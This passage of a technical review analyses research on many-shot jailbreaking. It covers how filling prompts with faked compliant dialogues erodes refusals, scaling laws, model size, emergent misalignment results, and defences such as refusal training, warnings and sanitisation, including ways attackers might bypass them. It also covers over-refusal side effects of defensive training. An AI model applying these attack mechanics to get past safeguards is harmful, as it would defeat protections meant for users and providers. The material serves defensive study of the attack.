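The power law could also come from how researchers average their results. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studies a different problem, in which a model makes many independent attempts at the same question and succeeds if any attempt does. (Schaeffer was also an author of the many-shot paper.) Previous studies had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts.

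This is puzzling, because the chance of failing on any single question should fall exponentially. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The explanation is that some questions are much harder than others. The table compares one question with p = 0.5 to a set of questions whose values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Attempts | Failure rate, one question with p = 0.5 | Average failure rate, evenly spread questions |
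|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 99 | almost zero | 1% |

The average failure rate for the mixed set is exactly 1/(k + 1), which approaches a power law with an exponent of 1 as *k* grows. The model solves the easy questions quickly, and almost all of the remaining failures come from questions where *p* is close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the exponent depends on how many of these very hard questions the set contains, and the slope is shallower when there are more of them.

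The tests used 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. The decline was exponential on individual questions, while the average usually followed a power law. Llama 3 8B was the exception, and its average fell faster than any power law. Repeated attempts had got it to comply with every request, so no very resistant requests remained to slow the decline in its average.

The same effect might explain the many-shot curve. If the NLL for each question fell exponentially with the number of examples, but at very different rates, the average could look like a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues did not make this conjecture. The decline on each question must be exponential when attempts are independent, but it need not be when examples are added to a prompt.

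There is some reason to expect a curve of this shape. If every example added the same amount of evidence for the harmful behaviour, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a one-word answer would eventually fall exponentially. Bigelow and colleagues found that the effect builds up more slowly, and added a discount factor to their model to account for this. Averaging over easy and hard questions could produce a similar slowdown.

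Plotting the NLL for each question, rather than the average, would test the conjecture. If it is correct, the exponent partly reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty, and a slow decline in the average could hide many requests for which compliance rises quickly as examples are added.

### Where gains from harmless examples stop

If the attack works through ordinary in-context learning, it should have the same limits. Several recent studies found that extra examples eventually stop helping, often well before 256. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek models on arithmetic problems in which addition comes before multiplication. Accuracy levelled off at around ten examples and mostly declined beyond 50, although the published graph shows only part of this trend.

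*MatheMagic* (2025) also tested altered arithmetic, with up to 512 examples. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano improved until about 32 examples and then levelled off, while two small Qwen models hardly improved. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), increasing the number of examples from a few to between 250 and 400 did not improve results on standard mathematics and science questions. The longer prompts led to more answers in the wrong format, and the model had probably already learned to solve many of the problems in training.

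The results depend heavily on the task. Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdapShot*, measured the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B on several standard tests:

| Task | 256 examples | 512 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 78.0% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 48.8% | 54.2% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.0% | 58.1% | out of memory |
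| MathQA (mathematics) | 48.3% | 23.2% | out of memory |

Even larger prompts caused a sharp drop in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), where performance fell steeply beyond 900 examples.

A plateau is compatible with a power law. With an exponent of 1, 90% of the gap that remained after the first example is gone by the tenth, so later examples can add little. Accuracy can also stay flat while the NLL continues to fall. But a decline needs another explanation, because in both the power law and the toy model, performance never gets worse as examples accumulate.

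Prompt length is one possible explanation for the curve's shape. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) found that adding demonstrations raised accuracy at first but eventually lowered it below the level with no demonstrations. It attributes the decline to the difficulty of reasoning over a long text and to distraction from the actual problem. Kim and colleagues' experiments suggest that length might help the attacker in a jailbreak, because a long prompt can weaken refusals as well as reasoning.

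Plateaus on arithmetic puzzles are therefore a poor guide to when harmful compliance will level off. The puzzles require applying an unfamiliar rule, whereas a model that complies with a harmful request can often rely on knowledge it already has. Open-ended tasks with long answers may be a closer comparison. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), performance on these tasks tended to keep improving from four examples to 128, possibly because longer answers contain more to learn from. Claude 2.0's compliance with policy-breaking requests had not levelled off either. The losses that Ou and colleagues measured appeared at 512 examples or more, beyond the longest prompts that Anil and colleagues tested.

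## Whether larger models are more susceptible

Anil and colleagues found that larger models often need fewer examples before they give a harmful answer. Their evidence comes from two families of Anthropic models, and the two analyses support partly different explanations.

### The comparison within the Claude 2.0 family

For the main test, Anil and colleagues ran the attack on five models from the Claude 2.0 family, labelled tiny, small, medium, large and huge. All five went through reinforcement learning after pretraining, so the main intended difference was the number of parameters. When the researchers fitted a separate power law to each model, the larger models had larger exponents. The larger models also needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer.

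The paper gives neither parameter counts nor fitted exponents, so readers can't calculate how much the exponent grows when a model doubles in size. It also doesn't identify the questions used for the graph. They were probably the yes/no personality questions, because the plotted NLLs are mostly between 0.1 and 1, while insulting answers had NLLs of around 100 in the other experiments. The paper refers readers to an appendix for the results on insults, but the appendix doesn't include them. The published comparison is therefore weak evidence about requests that need a long, detailed answer.

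A larger exponent matters most in long prompts, and a higher intercept can hide it in short ones. Suppose that a smaller model has C = 2 and α = 0.4, while a larger one resists more at first (C = 4) but learns faster (α = 0.6). Neither has a floor, and the answer is one word long:

| Examples | Probability of the harmful answer, smaller model | Probability of the harmful answer, larger model |
|---|---|---|
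| 4 | 32% | 18% |
| 32 | 61% | 61% |
| 256 | 80% | 87% |

The smaller model would need about 9,500 examples to reach 95%, and the larger one about 1,400. A developer who tested both models with only four examples would conclude that the larger one was safer.

In their post for general readers, Anil and colleagues explain the result by saying that larger models tend to be better at in-context learning, "at least on some tasks". If the attack works through in-context learning, it should work better on larger models.

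Other research gives this explanation some support. Larger models can override associations from their training when the examples in a prompt contradict them, according to earlier work summarised in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) trained toy models with one to 16 layers on synthetic sequences, using about the same computation for each. The models with one or two layers did not learn from examples. Longer examples made learning more efficient, particularly in the larger models. But the largest model had only 114 million parameters, and the task was unrelated to harm.

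Anil and colleagues write in their preprint that the attack "tends to be more effective on larger models", and in the conference version they use "often". Both wordings allow for exceptions, and the second analysis suggests where some of them might be.

### Trading model size against examples

The second analysis returns to the bounded power law, which Anil and colleagues had fitted to the psychopathy results of a family of models older than Claude 2.0. The family had four sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters.

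The researchers used the fitted curves to find combinations of model size and number of examples that give the same NLL. For instance, if a small model reaches an NLL of 0.3 with 64 examples and a larger one reaches it with 16, the increase in size has the same effect as adding 48 examples to the small model's prompt. On a graph of model size against number of examples, they drew lines joining the points with equal NLL, for values from 0.5 down to 0.1, which correspond to probabilities of about 61% to 90%.

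An attacker who can't write a longer prompt might get the same result from a larger model. However, the graph's size axis has no numbers, so the graph doesn't show how many examples a tenfold increase in parameters would replace.

### The double scaling law

To describe the effects of size and examples together, Anil and colleagues proposed what they call a double scaling law. It predicts the NLL from the number of examples, *n*, and the number of parameters, *N*:

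NLL = C_n·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α_n) + C_N·(1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

The first term is the bounded power law without its floor, and it falls as the prompt gets longer. The second term replaces the floor, *K*, and falls as the model gets larger. All six constants, including α_n, the exponent for examples, are the same for every model in the family. Under this law, a larger model starts from a lower NLL but does not learn faster.

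Even so, a larger model needs fewer examples to reach a given NLL. Take C_n = 12, n_c = 4 and α_n = 0.5, and suppose that the size term is 6 for a smaller model and 4 for a larger one:

| Target NLL | Examples needed, smaller model | Examples needed, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 12 |
| 7 | 572 | 60 |
| 6 | no number is enough | 140 |

The gap between the models widens at lower targets because the smaller model is approaching its floor. A larger model can therefore need fewer examples without learning faster from them.

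The double law fitted the older family's results well on TruthfulQA for prompts of up to about 128 examples, and on GSM8K for up to about 16. The fit is better evidence for the shared exponent than for the exact effect of size, because a size term with three adjustable constants can match almost any results from only four model sizes.

Anil and colleagues say that the double law does not seem to hold for the psychopathy questions, but they do not explain how it fails. One possibility is that the exponent rises with model size on these questions, as it did in the Claude 2.0 family. On the two harmless sets, a single exponent fit all four model sizes. Larger models therefore do not always learn faster in context, and whether they do may depend on the task.

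Curve fitting could also explain part of the apparent conflict. A high floor makes a curve look flatter on a log-log graph. In the example above, increasing the number of examples from 12 to 60 lowers the smaller model's NLL from 12 to 9, or 25%, and the larger model's from 10 to 7, or 30%. A researcher who assumed a floor of zero would wrongly conclude that the larger model had a larger exponent. Anil and colleagues do not publish the floor for each size, so readers can't tell how much of the difference in exponents the floors might explain.

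### What else changes with size

Comparing models from one family removes many differences, but not all. The same refusal training can affect models of different sizes differently. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, larger toy models needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted. A developer may also put more safety work into its largest model, which more people use and which could do more harm. Either difference could change the intercept, and so the number of examples an attack needs, even if the models learn equally well from examples.

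Differences in how well models handle long prompts also complicate comparisons by size. Many of the models that Arora and colleagues tested performed worse near the end of their context windows, so the researchers discarded the last 10% of each window. A small model may seem to resist the attack only because it stops using the examples in a long prompt sooner than a large model does.

Larger models may also be better at following instructions, including a warning not to imitate the examples. If so, a larger model could be more vulnerable to the basic attack but less vulnerable in a product that adds such a warning.

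Models from different developers can differ in training data, design and refusal training as well as size. Kim and colleagues point out that even developers of open-weight models often keep their safety-training methods private, so researchers can't correct for these differences. The original comparison of five models therefore can't isolate the effect of size. For example, Llama 2 70B has ten times as many parameters as Mistral 7B, but different companies trained the two models using different methods.

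*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* by Dai and Patel (2026) shows that size explains little of the difference in susceptibility between models from different developers. They gave four models prompts containing 4 to 128 examples of an assistant complying, and varied the share that were harmful. They tested each of 1,404 harmful requests from three public benchmarks with two different samples of examples, and used a classifier to count refusals. In a further test, they kept the number of harmful examples fixed and added harmless ones. The last column below gives the estimated effect of adding harmless examples, and a negative number means that they made the model less likely to comply with a harmful request.

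| Model | Parameters | Compliance as the harmful share rises | Effect of harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | generally rises | −0.18 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | stays low | +0.03 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | generally rises | −0.20 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 32 billion | generally rises | −0.01 (not significant) |

The most resistant model is neither the largest nor the smallest. Gemma 4 behaves more like Llama 3.1, which is about a quarter of its size, than like OLMo 3.1, which is nearly the same size. Dai and Patel guess that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to resist many-shot attacks.

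They also compared same-size versions of OLMo 3.1 from different stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, harmless examples made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. This effect disappeared after a further stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training can therefore change how examples affect a model's compliance, independently of its size.

### Other evidence from 2024 to 2026

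Kim and colleagues report that larger models were more vulnerable to prompts filled with meaningless text, which also contained an instruction encouraging harmful behaviour. Meaningless text contains no examples of compliance to learn from, so if larger models really are more vulnerable to it, better in-context learning can't be the whole explanation for the effect of size. They fitted no power laws, so their results can't be used to tell whether the exponent grows with size.

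Arora and colleagues tested a much wider range of sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, using seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families. They measured the probability of the target answer after each example on reasoning questions, personality questions and harmful requests from HarmBench. Such data could be used to test the effect of size directly, but across the seven models they mainly compared how closely several formulas fit the curves. A good fit doesn't mean that a model is easy to attack. For example, the power law fitted Llama 3.1 8B more closely than either Llama 3.2 1B or Llama 3.1 405B, but this doesn't show which of the three needed the fewest examples.

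Research on emergent misalignment asks whether bad examples in one narrow field make a model behave badly in general. Liu and colleagues put examples of reckless advice in a prompt and then asked unrelated questions, such as how to cope with isolation after moving abroad. A judge model scored the answers, and human raters checked a sample of its scores. With eight examples of risky financial advice, the share of misaligned answers varied widely between models:

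| Model | Misaligned answers | Answers sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.6% | 32 |
| Grok 4.1 | 10.9% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.6% | 128 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 | 0% | 32 each |

Zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, but the contrast with Gemini is too large to be chance. Highly capable models can therefore differ greatly in how they respond to the same examples. Since these models come from different developers, we can't tell whether size contributes to the difference.

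The same researchers tested four sizes of Qwen 2.5, which is closer to a fair comparison of size. With eight financial examples, the rate was 2.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0% for the 14-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter models. The largest model stayed at 0% with 64 and 128 examples. These results show no sign that larger models are more susceptible, but the rates are too close to zero to rule it out, so the NLL would be a better measure.

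Gemini's rate of misaligned answers was about 40% with two to eight financial examples but fell to 9.4% with 32 and 7.8% with 64, as refusals became more common. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, so the cause could be the particular examples or the length of the prompt. If the pattern is real, it is the reverse of many-shot jailbreaking. A model may extend bad behaviour to unrelated questions through a different process from the one that makes it comply with harmful requests, so a model that resists one may not resist the other.

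None of these studies, and no other known study, repeats the 2024 comparison by fitting power laws to the NLL of harmful answers across several sizes of one model family. The claim that larger models learn harmful behaviour faster from examples therefore still rests on Anthropic's own models from 2023 and earlier. A stronger test would fit the curves to an open-weight family before and after refusal training, to show whether any effect of size already exists in the base models.

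## Training models to resist

Two papers tested whether more refusal training can fix many-shot jailbreaking, and they reached different conclusions. Anil and colleagues found that the training increased the number of examples the attack needed but did not stop the NLL of harmful answers from falling as examples were added. Ackerman and Panickssery found that training flattened the curve almost completely, at least for prompts of up to 48 examples.

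### What training would have to change

Anil and colleagues judge a defence by its effect on the constants in the power law. A higher intercept, C, only delays the attack, because the attacker can compensate with a longer prompt. To stop the attack at every length, training would have to either bring the exponent, α, close to zero, so that extra examples no longer help, or raise the floor, K, until the harmful answer stayed unlikely however long the prompt was. For a one-word answer, a floor of 4.6 would cap the probability at 1%.

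The delay can still be long, especially if the slope is shallow. If the NLL has no floor, multiplying C by a factor *f* multiplies the number of examples needed to reach a given NLL by f^(1/α). If α is 0.08, roughly the slope of the curves for policy-breaking requests, raising C by 20% multiplies the number of examples by almost ten.

Anil and colleagues accept that such a delay might be enough for a product with a limited context window. They doubt it would last, partly because an attacker can bring the intercept back down by combining the examples with another kind of attack.

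### Ordinary refusal training

The team began with the standard training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They measured the NLL of insulting answers at several points during supervised fine-tuning and again during reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, they also measured it on the deception questions. In all three cases the curve moved up as training went on but did not become less steep. (A caption in the paper says that training lowered the intercept. The main text says it rose, which fits the definition.)

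The rise was sharpest during reinforcement learning, and it might have had little to do with safety. Reinforcement learning can make a model more confident in its preferred wording, which lowers the probability of every other answer. The effect resembles a lower temperature, the setting *T* in the formula that turns a model's score *z* for each token into a probability:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

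Raising the temperature spreads probability more evenly across tokens. If reinforcement learning had merely made the model overconfident, by concentrating probability on the highest-scoring tokens, a higher temperature would undo the rise in the intercept. Anil and colleagues tested this by measuring Claude 2.0 on the insults at six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. The NLL was lowest at 1.3, but the improvement over the normal setting of 1 was small compared with the rise during reinforcement learning, so overconfidence explains only a small part of that rise.

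This control tests only for uniform sharpening. Training can also change a model's word choice and formatting, which would make a fixed insulting answer less likely even if the model were still just as likely to insult people.

Anil and colleagues also found no significant shift in the floor during supervised or reinforcement learning. This result matters little because the floor is hard to interpret on long answers.

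Claude 2.0's harmful response rates give firmer evidence that ordinary training is not enough, because the model had already been through all of it.

### Targeted supervised training

Next, the researchers trained a model on the attack itself. Each training prompt contained one to ten examples and a final question, and the model was trained to give a harmless reply every time. The questions in the examples, the answers in the examples and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, which made eight combinations. Some prompts, for instance, put harmful examples before a harmless question, and others put harmless examples before a harmful one. The researchers wanted the model to reply well whatever came before, without losing its ability to use long prompts.

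Training used about 1.07 billion tokens. The researchers then tested prompts with up to 30 examples, three times as many as in the longest training prompts. Harmful answers became less likely overall, but they still grew more likely as the prompt included more harmful examples, with their negative log-likelihood (NLL) falling at about the same rate as before training. This happened whether the questions in the prompt were harmful or innocent.

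For harmless answers, by contrast, the slope of the curve went to zero after enough training, so adding harmless examples no longer made a harmless answer more likely. The model had apparently learned harmless replies so well that examples of them had no further effect. Training can therefore remove the effect of examples on one kind of answer but not on another.

The result on harmful answers has a weakness, because examples can make the wording of a long answer easier to predict even if they no longer affect compliance. In this invented case, training stops the attack completely:

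| | Before training, 1 example | Before training, 30 examples | After training, 1 example | After training, 30 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of complying | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| −log P(complies) | 9.2 | 0.7 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| −log P(these words, given that it complies) | 280 | 240 | 280 | 240 |
| NLL | 289.2 | 240.7 | 293.8 | 253.8 |

The average slope on a log-log graph falls from 0.054 before training to 0.043 after it. After training, examples no longer affect compliance at all, yet the curve has moved up and become only a fifth less steep. On a graph without error bars, a researcher could easily mistake this for a change in the intercept alone.

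The NLLs in the real experiment were about this size, roughly 250 to 310. The invented case shows only that these curves can't rule out that targeted training worked. The harmful response rate after training would be a much better test, but Anil and colleagues report only the NLL for these experiments.

### Targeted reinforcement learning

The same team tried to counter the attack with reinforcement learning, using a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. They replaced the prompts meant to teach harmlessness in the usual training mix with many-shot prompts of up to ten examples. Training then penalised the model's harmful replies.

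Over 200 training steps, the intercept for harmful answers rose and the exponent stayed the same. Changing the share of many-shot prompts in the training mix, up to half, made no qualitative difference.

Harmless answers also became less likely during this training, which had not happened under supervised fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues suggest that the model's style drifted away from the fixed harmless answers they used for scoring, because most of its training was on general conversation. If so, the same drift would have made the fixed harmful answers less likely. Some of the rise in the intercept may then come from a change of style rather than greater resistance.

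Reinforcement learning is also limited because it can only penalise answers the model writes. Once the model stops giving harmful answers to prompts with ten examples, there is little left to penalise, even if it would still comply with prompts that contain 100.

Anil and colleagues conclude that none of these methods provides lasting protection, though they leave open the possibility that a qualitatively different kind of training would. The measured response rates support this conclusion for ordinary training. For targeted training, their conclusion about arbitrarily long prompts is based on NLL curves and, in the supervised case, on tests with at most 30 examples.

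### Training on longer prompts

Ackerman and Panickssery trained on longer prompts. They used about 4,000 examples to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. The many-shot prompts contained 8 to 65 insulting exchanges, or 8 to 49 exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions. Each prompt ended with the reply the model should give, either a refusal or a polite answer. They trained the model only on that final reply, so it did not learn to produce the bad answers that came earlier in the prompt.

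They also mixed in ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, to preserve the model's conversational style and its ability to learn from examples.

The paper combines this training with input sanitisation. A chat model relies on special marker tokens to tell where each speaker's turn begins. A company that hosts the model can remove those markers from anything a user types, so an attacker has to imitate a dialogue in plain text. Ackerman and Panickssery simulated this by testing prompts with improvised speaker labels, and they also used such labels in half of their many-shot training prompts.

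Sanitisation cleans the text inside a user's message, so it would not by itself stop the basic attack through an API that accepts a conversation history. In that case, the provider's software adds the real markers to the invented replies. Fine-tuning does not depend on who hosts the model, so a developer can also use it to protect open-weight models, although anyone with the weights can remove the protection with further training.

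### Slopes before and after

Each test prompt contained between 0 and 48 examples, followed by a final question. The researchers took 100 final questions from each of four collections. Two of these, a collection of harmful requests and the collection of insults, had also supplied training prompts, so the researchers tested on questions they had held back. The other two collections were not used in training.

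For each condition, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the average NLL per token. A negative slope means that the harmful answer becomes more likely as the prompt gets longer. Sanitisation significantly flattened the untuned model's slopes on all three sets of harmful requests, so the original slopes there were steeper than the sanitised ones:

| Condition | Harmful requests, set 1 (used in training) | Harmful requests, set 2 (new) | Harmful requests, set 3 (new) | Insults (used in training) |
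|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | steeper than −0.022 | steeper than −0.003 | steeper than −0.007 | −0.013 |
| Untuned, sanitised | −0.022 | −0.003 | −0.007 | −0.013 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.011 | +0.010 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Fine-tuned, sanitised | −0.013 | +0.003 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

The margins of error are 0.001 or 0.002. Fine-tuning removed the downward slope on three of the four sets. Oddly, the exception is a set that the researchers had used in training. Its slope is shallower than before but still clearly negative. Sanitisation alone had no effect on the slope on the insults.

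The intercepts and final values in the paper imply that each of these slopes is the change per doubling of the number of examples, not a value of α. The exponent is the slope's size multiplied by about 1.4 if the researchers took natural logarithms of the NLL, or by 3.3 if they used base 10. The untuned model's exponent on the insults was therefore between 0.02 and 0.04, which was already small.

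### Judged responses

Ackerman and Panickssery also had the models write answers, which avoids the problem of exact wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each answer was appropriate. The prompts contained 48 examples, or 28 for the third set of harmful requests. Where the judges differed, the table gives both figures for the share of inappropriate answers:

| Condition | Harmful requests, set 1 | Harmful requests, set 2 | Harmful requests, set 3 | Insults |
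|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 44–46% | 29% | 21–22% | 96–97% |
| Untuned, sanitised | 1% | 0% | 0% | 54–73% |
| Fine-tuned | 2% | 1% | 4% | 0–3% |
| Fine-tuned, sanitised | 2–3% | 0% | 0–1% | 1–2% |

This is the strongest result in either paper. A model that insulted nearly every user when given 48 examples almost never did so after a modest amount of extra training. The protection extended to two sets of requests that were not in the training data.

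Sanitisation alone was just as effective against the harmful requests. On the first set it cut inappropriate answers to 1%, even though the slope remained at −0.022. This is possible because the response rate depends on how far the curve has already fallen, while the slope indicates what may happen in longer prompts. Sanitisation worked much less well on the insults. The judges' figures for the same answers were 54% and 73%, so the exact rate is uncertain.

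The near-zero rates also call for some caution. The researchers had the model choose its most likely token at every step, which gives one answer per question. An ordinary chatbot samples more randomly, so an attacker who asks again may get a different answer. Even under the test's own conditions, a result of zero in 100 answers is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

### Effects on other abilities

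Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones too. Ackerman and Panickssery tested for this with 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that look harmful, all sampled from OR-Bench. The fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than the original model did, and at least as many of the harmful ones.

On MT-Bench, a standard test of multi-turn conversation, the fine-tuned model did as well as the original. The results for long, harmless conversations were less clear. Judges who saw both models' answers side by side tended to prefer the original's. In the published examples, the fine-tuned model gives shorter replies with fewer lists and less detail. When the judges assessed each answer alone, Claude rated 88% of the fine-tuned model's replies as appropriate, against 93% of the original's, and GPT-4 rated 69% as appropriate, against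 78%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but GPT-4's ratings are compatible with a true decline of as much as 21 percentage points. The researchers suspect that training on a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix the change in style.

The most important check was whether this training also weakened useful in-context learning. Ackerman and Panickssery gave the model up to 64 strings of ones and zeros, each followed by the same string rewritten as "odds" and "evens", with no instructions. The fine-tuned model learned the task as well as the original model did. A developer can therefore weaken a model's response to harmful examples without a general loss of in-context learning, but the task is simple and resembles the number puzzles in the training data, so the result is weak evidence about harder tasks.

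The researchers also tried adding vectors to the model's activations to help it distinguish its own words from a user's. Small changes had no effect, and larger ones disrupted ordinary use of the prompt as well as the attack. Building such vectors into the model during fine-tuning worked no better than fine-tuning alone. Training on the invented assistant's lines as well as the final reply greatly flattened the slopes, but the team abandoned this method because the model might also have learned the bad behaviour in those lines.

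### Why the two papers may disagree

The length of the training prompts is the most likely reason for the different results. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten examples and tested on up to 30, which puts much of their curve beyond the training range. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 examples and tested on up to 48, so their model had to generalise to new requests but not to prompts longer than those in training.

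Training on short prompts may also be less effective. The finished Claude 2.0 rarely complied with policy-breaking requests after ten or fewer examples, so a training set limited to that number may contain few cases in which the examples would have changed the model's behaviour. In Llama's training prompts, by contrast, dozens of examples often pushed the original model towards a bad answer, which training could then correct.

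More training can't explain Llama's better result. Its 4,000 training examples, at no more than 8,192 tokens each, total at most 33 million tokens. The supervised experiment on Claude used over 30 times as many.

The models also differ. Llama 3.1 8B is small and comes from another company, and its exponents may be easier to change. Neither paper tested the other's training method on its own model, so the effect of using a different model is unknown.

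The two teams also measured the NLL differently. Anil and colleagues summed it over all the tokens of an answer, while Ackerman and Panickssery averaged it per token. For answers of equal length *L*, log(NLL/L) = log NLL − log L, so averaging shifts the whole curve down and leaves its slope unchanged. Averaging affects the slope only when answers vary in length, because long answers then dominate the sum.

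Fitting a straight line may matter more, because a straight line cannot represent a floor. As in the comparison of model sizes, part of the flattening in Llama could therefore come from a higher floor rather than a smaller exponent. Anil and colleagues would count a smaller exponent as a success, and also a higher floor if it were high enough.

On the second set of harmful requests, the slopes were positive, meaning that extra examples made the harmful answer less likely. The power law does not allow this, even with a floor or a small exponent. The fine-tuned model may have learned to treat a long run of harmful exchanges as a signal to refuse, since every such run in its training ended in a refusal. If so, it would be recognising the attack, and its resistance might depend on how closely a new prompt resembled the ones in training.

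### Whether the protection would last in longer prompts

A flat slope up to 48 examples does not establish a flat slope at 500. Under the bounded power law, training might only postpone the point, *n_c*, at which the curve starts to bend. Suppose that it raised *n_c* from 10 to 500 and left the exponent at 0.5, with no floor. The table gives the NLL as a percentage of its value with no examples:

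| Examples | n_c = 10 | n_c = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 48 | 42% | 96% |
| 500 | 14% | 71% |
| 3,000 | 6% | 38% |

Training only delays the fall in the curve, but a team that stopped testing at 48 examples would see an almost flat curve and might conclude that training had removed the exponent.

Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the curve might bend downwards in longer prompts. They reply that the slope in the original study did not change up to hundreds of examples, and that training on longer attacks might solve the problem if it arose. The first point is weak because the long curves in the original study came from models without this kind of training. The second is plausible, but they did not test it.

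For the set on which the slope stayed negative, they estimate that harmful answers begin to appear when the NLL per token drops to about 1, and that the fine-tuned model would reach this level at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. This forecast is very sensitive to the slope. Their own fitted line reaches that level at about 550 examples, and slopes within the margin of error put it anywhere from about 210 to 2,200.

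They also describe 32,000 tokens as four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. That may be a limit of their own set-up, because it appears too low for Llama 3.1, which Kim and colleagues ran on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. If the forecast is right, an attacker could reach the point of failure with a quarter of a 128,000-token window. Researchers could also use that window to test the fine-tuned model with several hundred examples in the prompt instead of extrapolating.

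Evidence from longer prompts is indirect. Dai and Patel found that GPT-OSS, which OpenAI may have trained against the attack, resisted prompts of up to 128 examples. They did not fit slopes, so their result can't show whether the exponent had changed. A direct test would train copies of one model on prompts of up to 10, 50 and 250 examples. It would then test each copy on prompts ten times as long as its training maximum, measuring its harmful response rate and its NLL on one-word answers.

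## Defences that leave the model unchanged

A company that runs a model for its users controls what goes into the model and what comes out. It can add text to each prompt, limit the length of prompts, check prompts and answers with a second model, or let the model reason for longer before it answers. These measures protect the service without changing the model's weights, so the model would respond to a many-shot prompt as before if someone ran it without them.

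### Refusal examples and warnings

Anil and colleagues tested two defences on Claude 2.0 that add text to the prompt. The first puts examples of refusals ahead of the attacker's examples, a method that Wei, Wang and Wang had proposed in their work on short attacks. Anil and colleagues recorded Claude 2.0's refusals of 20 harmful questions, checked them by hand, and placed the same 20 exchanges at the start of every prompt.

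The second defence puts a warning before the prompt and a one-sentence reminder after it. The warning tells the model that the coming question may be a trick and that it is free to refuse, but that the question may also be harmless, so it should consider the intent. The two texts together are fewer than 80 words long.

The tests used 256 harmful questions and prompts with 8 to 205 examples. The results at 205 examples were:

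| Defence | Harmful response rate |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| 20 refusals before the prompt | 54% |
| Warning before and after the prompt | 2% |

Shorter prompts gave the same pattern. The refusals lowered the rate slightly, and the warning kept it low throughout.

The paper attributes these figures to the deception category, but they probably cover all four categories. According to an appendix, the questions came from every category, and 61% is closer to the main experiment's four-category average at 205 examples (59%) than to its result for deception alone (73%).

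The refusals may have done little because the attacker's examples outnumbered them. Twenty refusals make up 71% of the examples in a prompt when the attacker supplies eight, but only 9% when the attacker supplies 205. To match the attacker one for one, a provider would have to add hundreds of refusals to every prompt, including harmless ones. Anil and colleagues consider it impractical to adjust a defence to the size of the attack. The drop from 61% to 54% is about 18 answers. That drop alone could be due to chance, but the small reductions at other lengths make a real effect more likely.

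The warning's effect is far too large to be chance. Its few dozen words outweighed 205 examples, which is relevant to whether trained refusal is only a prior. The exact 2% figure is less certain. It corresponds to about five answers, and a classifier with 98% accuracy would mislabel about that many even if the model had refused every request.

Anil and colleagues didn't report the NLL with the warning in place, so their results can't show whether it flattened the curve or only raised it. The difference matters in longer prompts. Suppose that compliance behaved like a one-word answer with no floor. A rate of 61% would then be an NLL of 0.49, and a rate of 2% would be an NLL of 3.9, about eight times as high. If the warning had only raised the intercept, the rate would return to 61% at the following lengths:

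| Exponent | Examples needed | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 13,000 | 3.9 million |
| α = 1 | 1,600 | 490,000 |

A million-token window is too short for the first prompt but has ample room for the second.

The researchers also didn't measure how often the warning makes the model refuse harmless requests, or test it against attackers who know about it and adapt. They tested the opening warning and the closing reminder only together, so it's unclear whether both are necessary.

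A later experiment suggests that added warnings do make models refuse more ordinary questions. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write reminders to add to the end of prompts. It revised each one up to five times, aiming for a reminder that stopped a known attack but still let the model answer a harmless question. The reminders reduced the average success of six kinds of attack, including many-shot jailbreaking. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary questions, by an amount the researchers considered acceptable. These reminders differed from the warning used on Claude 2.0, so the size of the effect may not be the same for that warning.

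### Shorter context windows

A limit on prompt length caps the number of examples, *n*, which stops the attacker from adding more to increase harmful compliance. It works whatever the curve's exponent is. It should also work if Kim and colleagues are right that prompt length matters more than the number of examples, because it restricts both.

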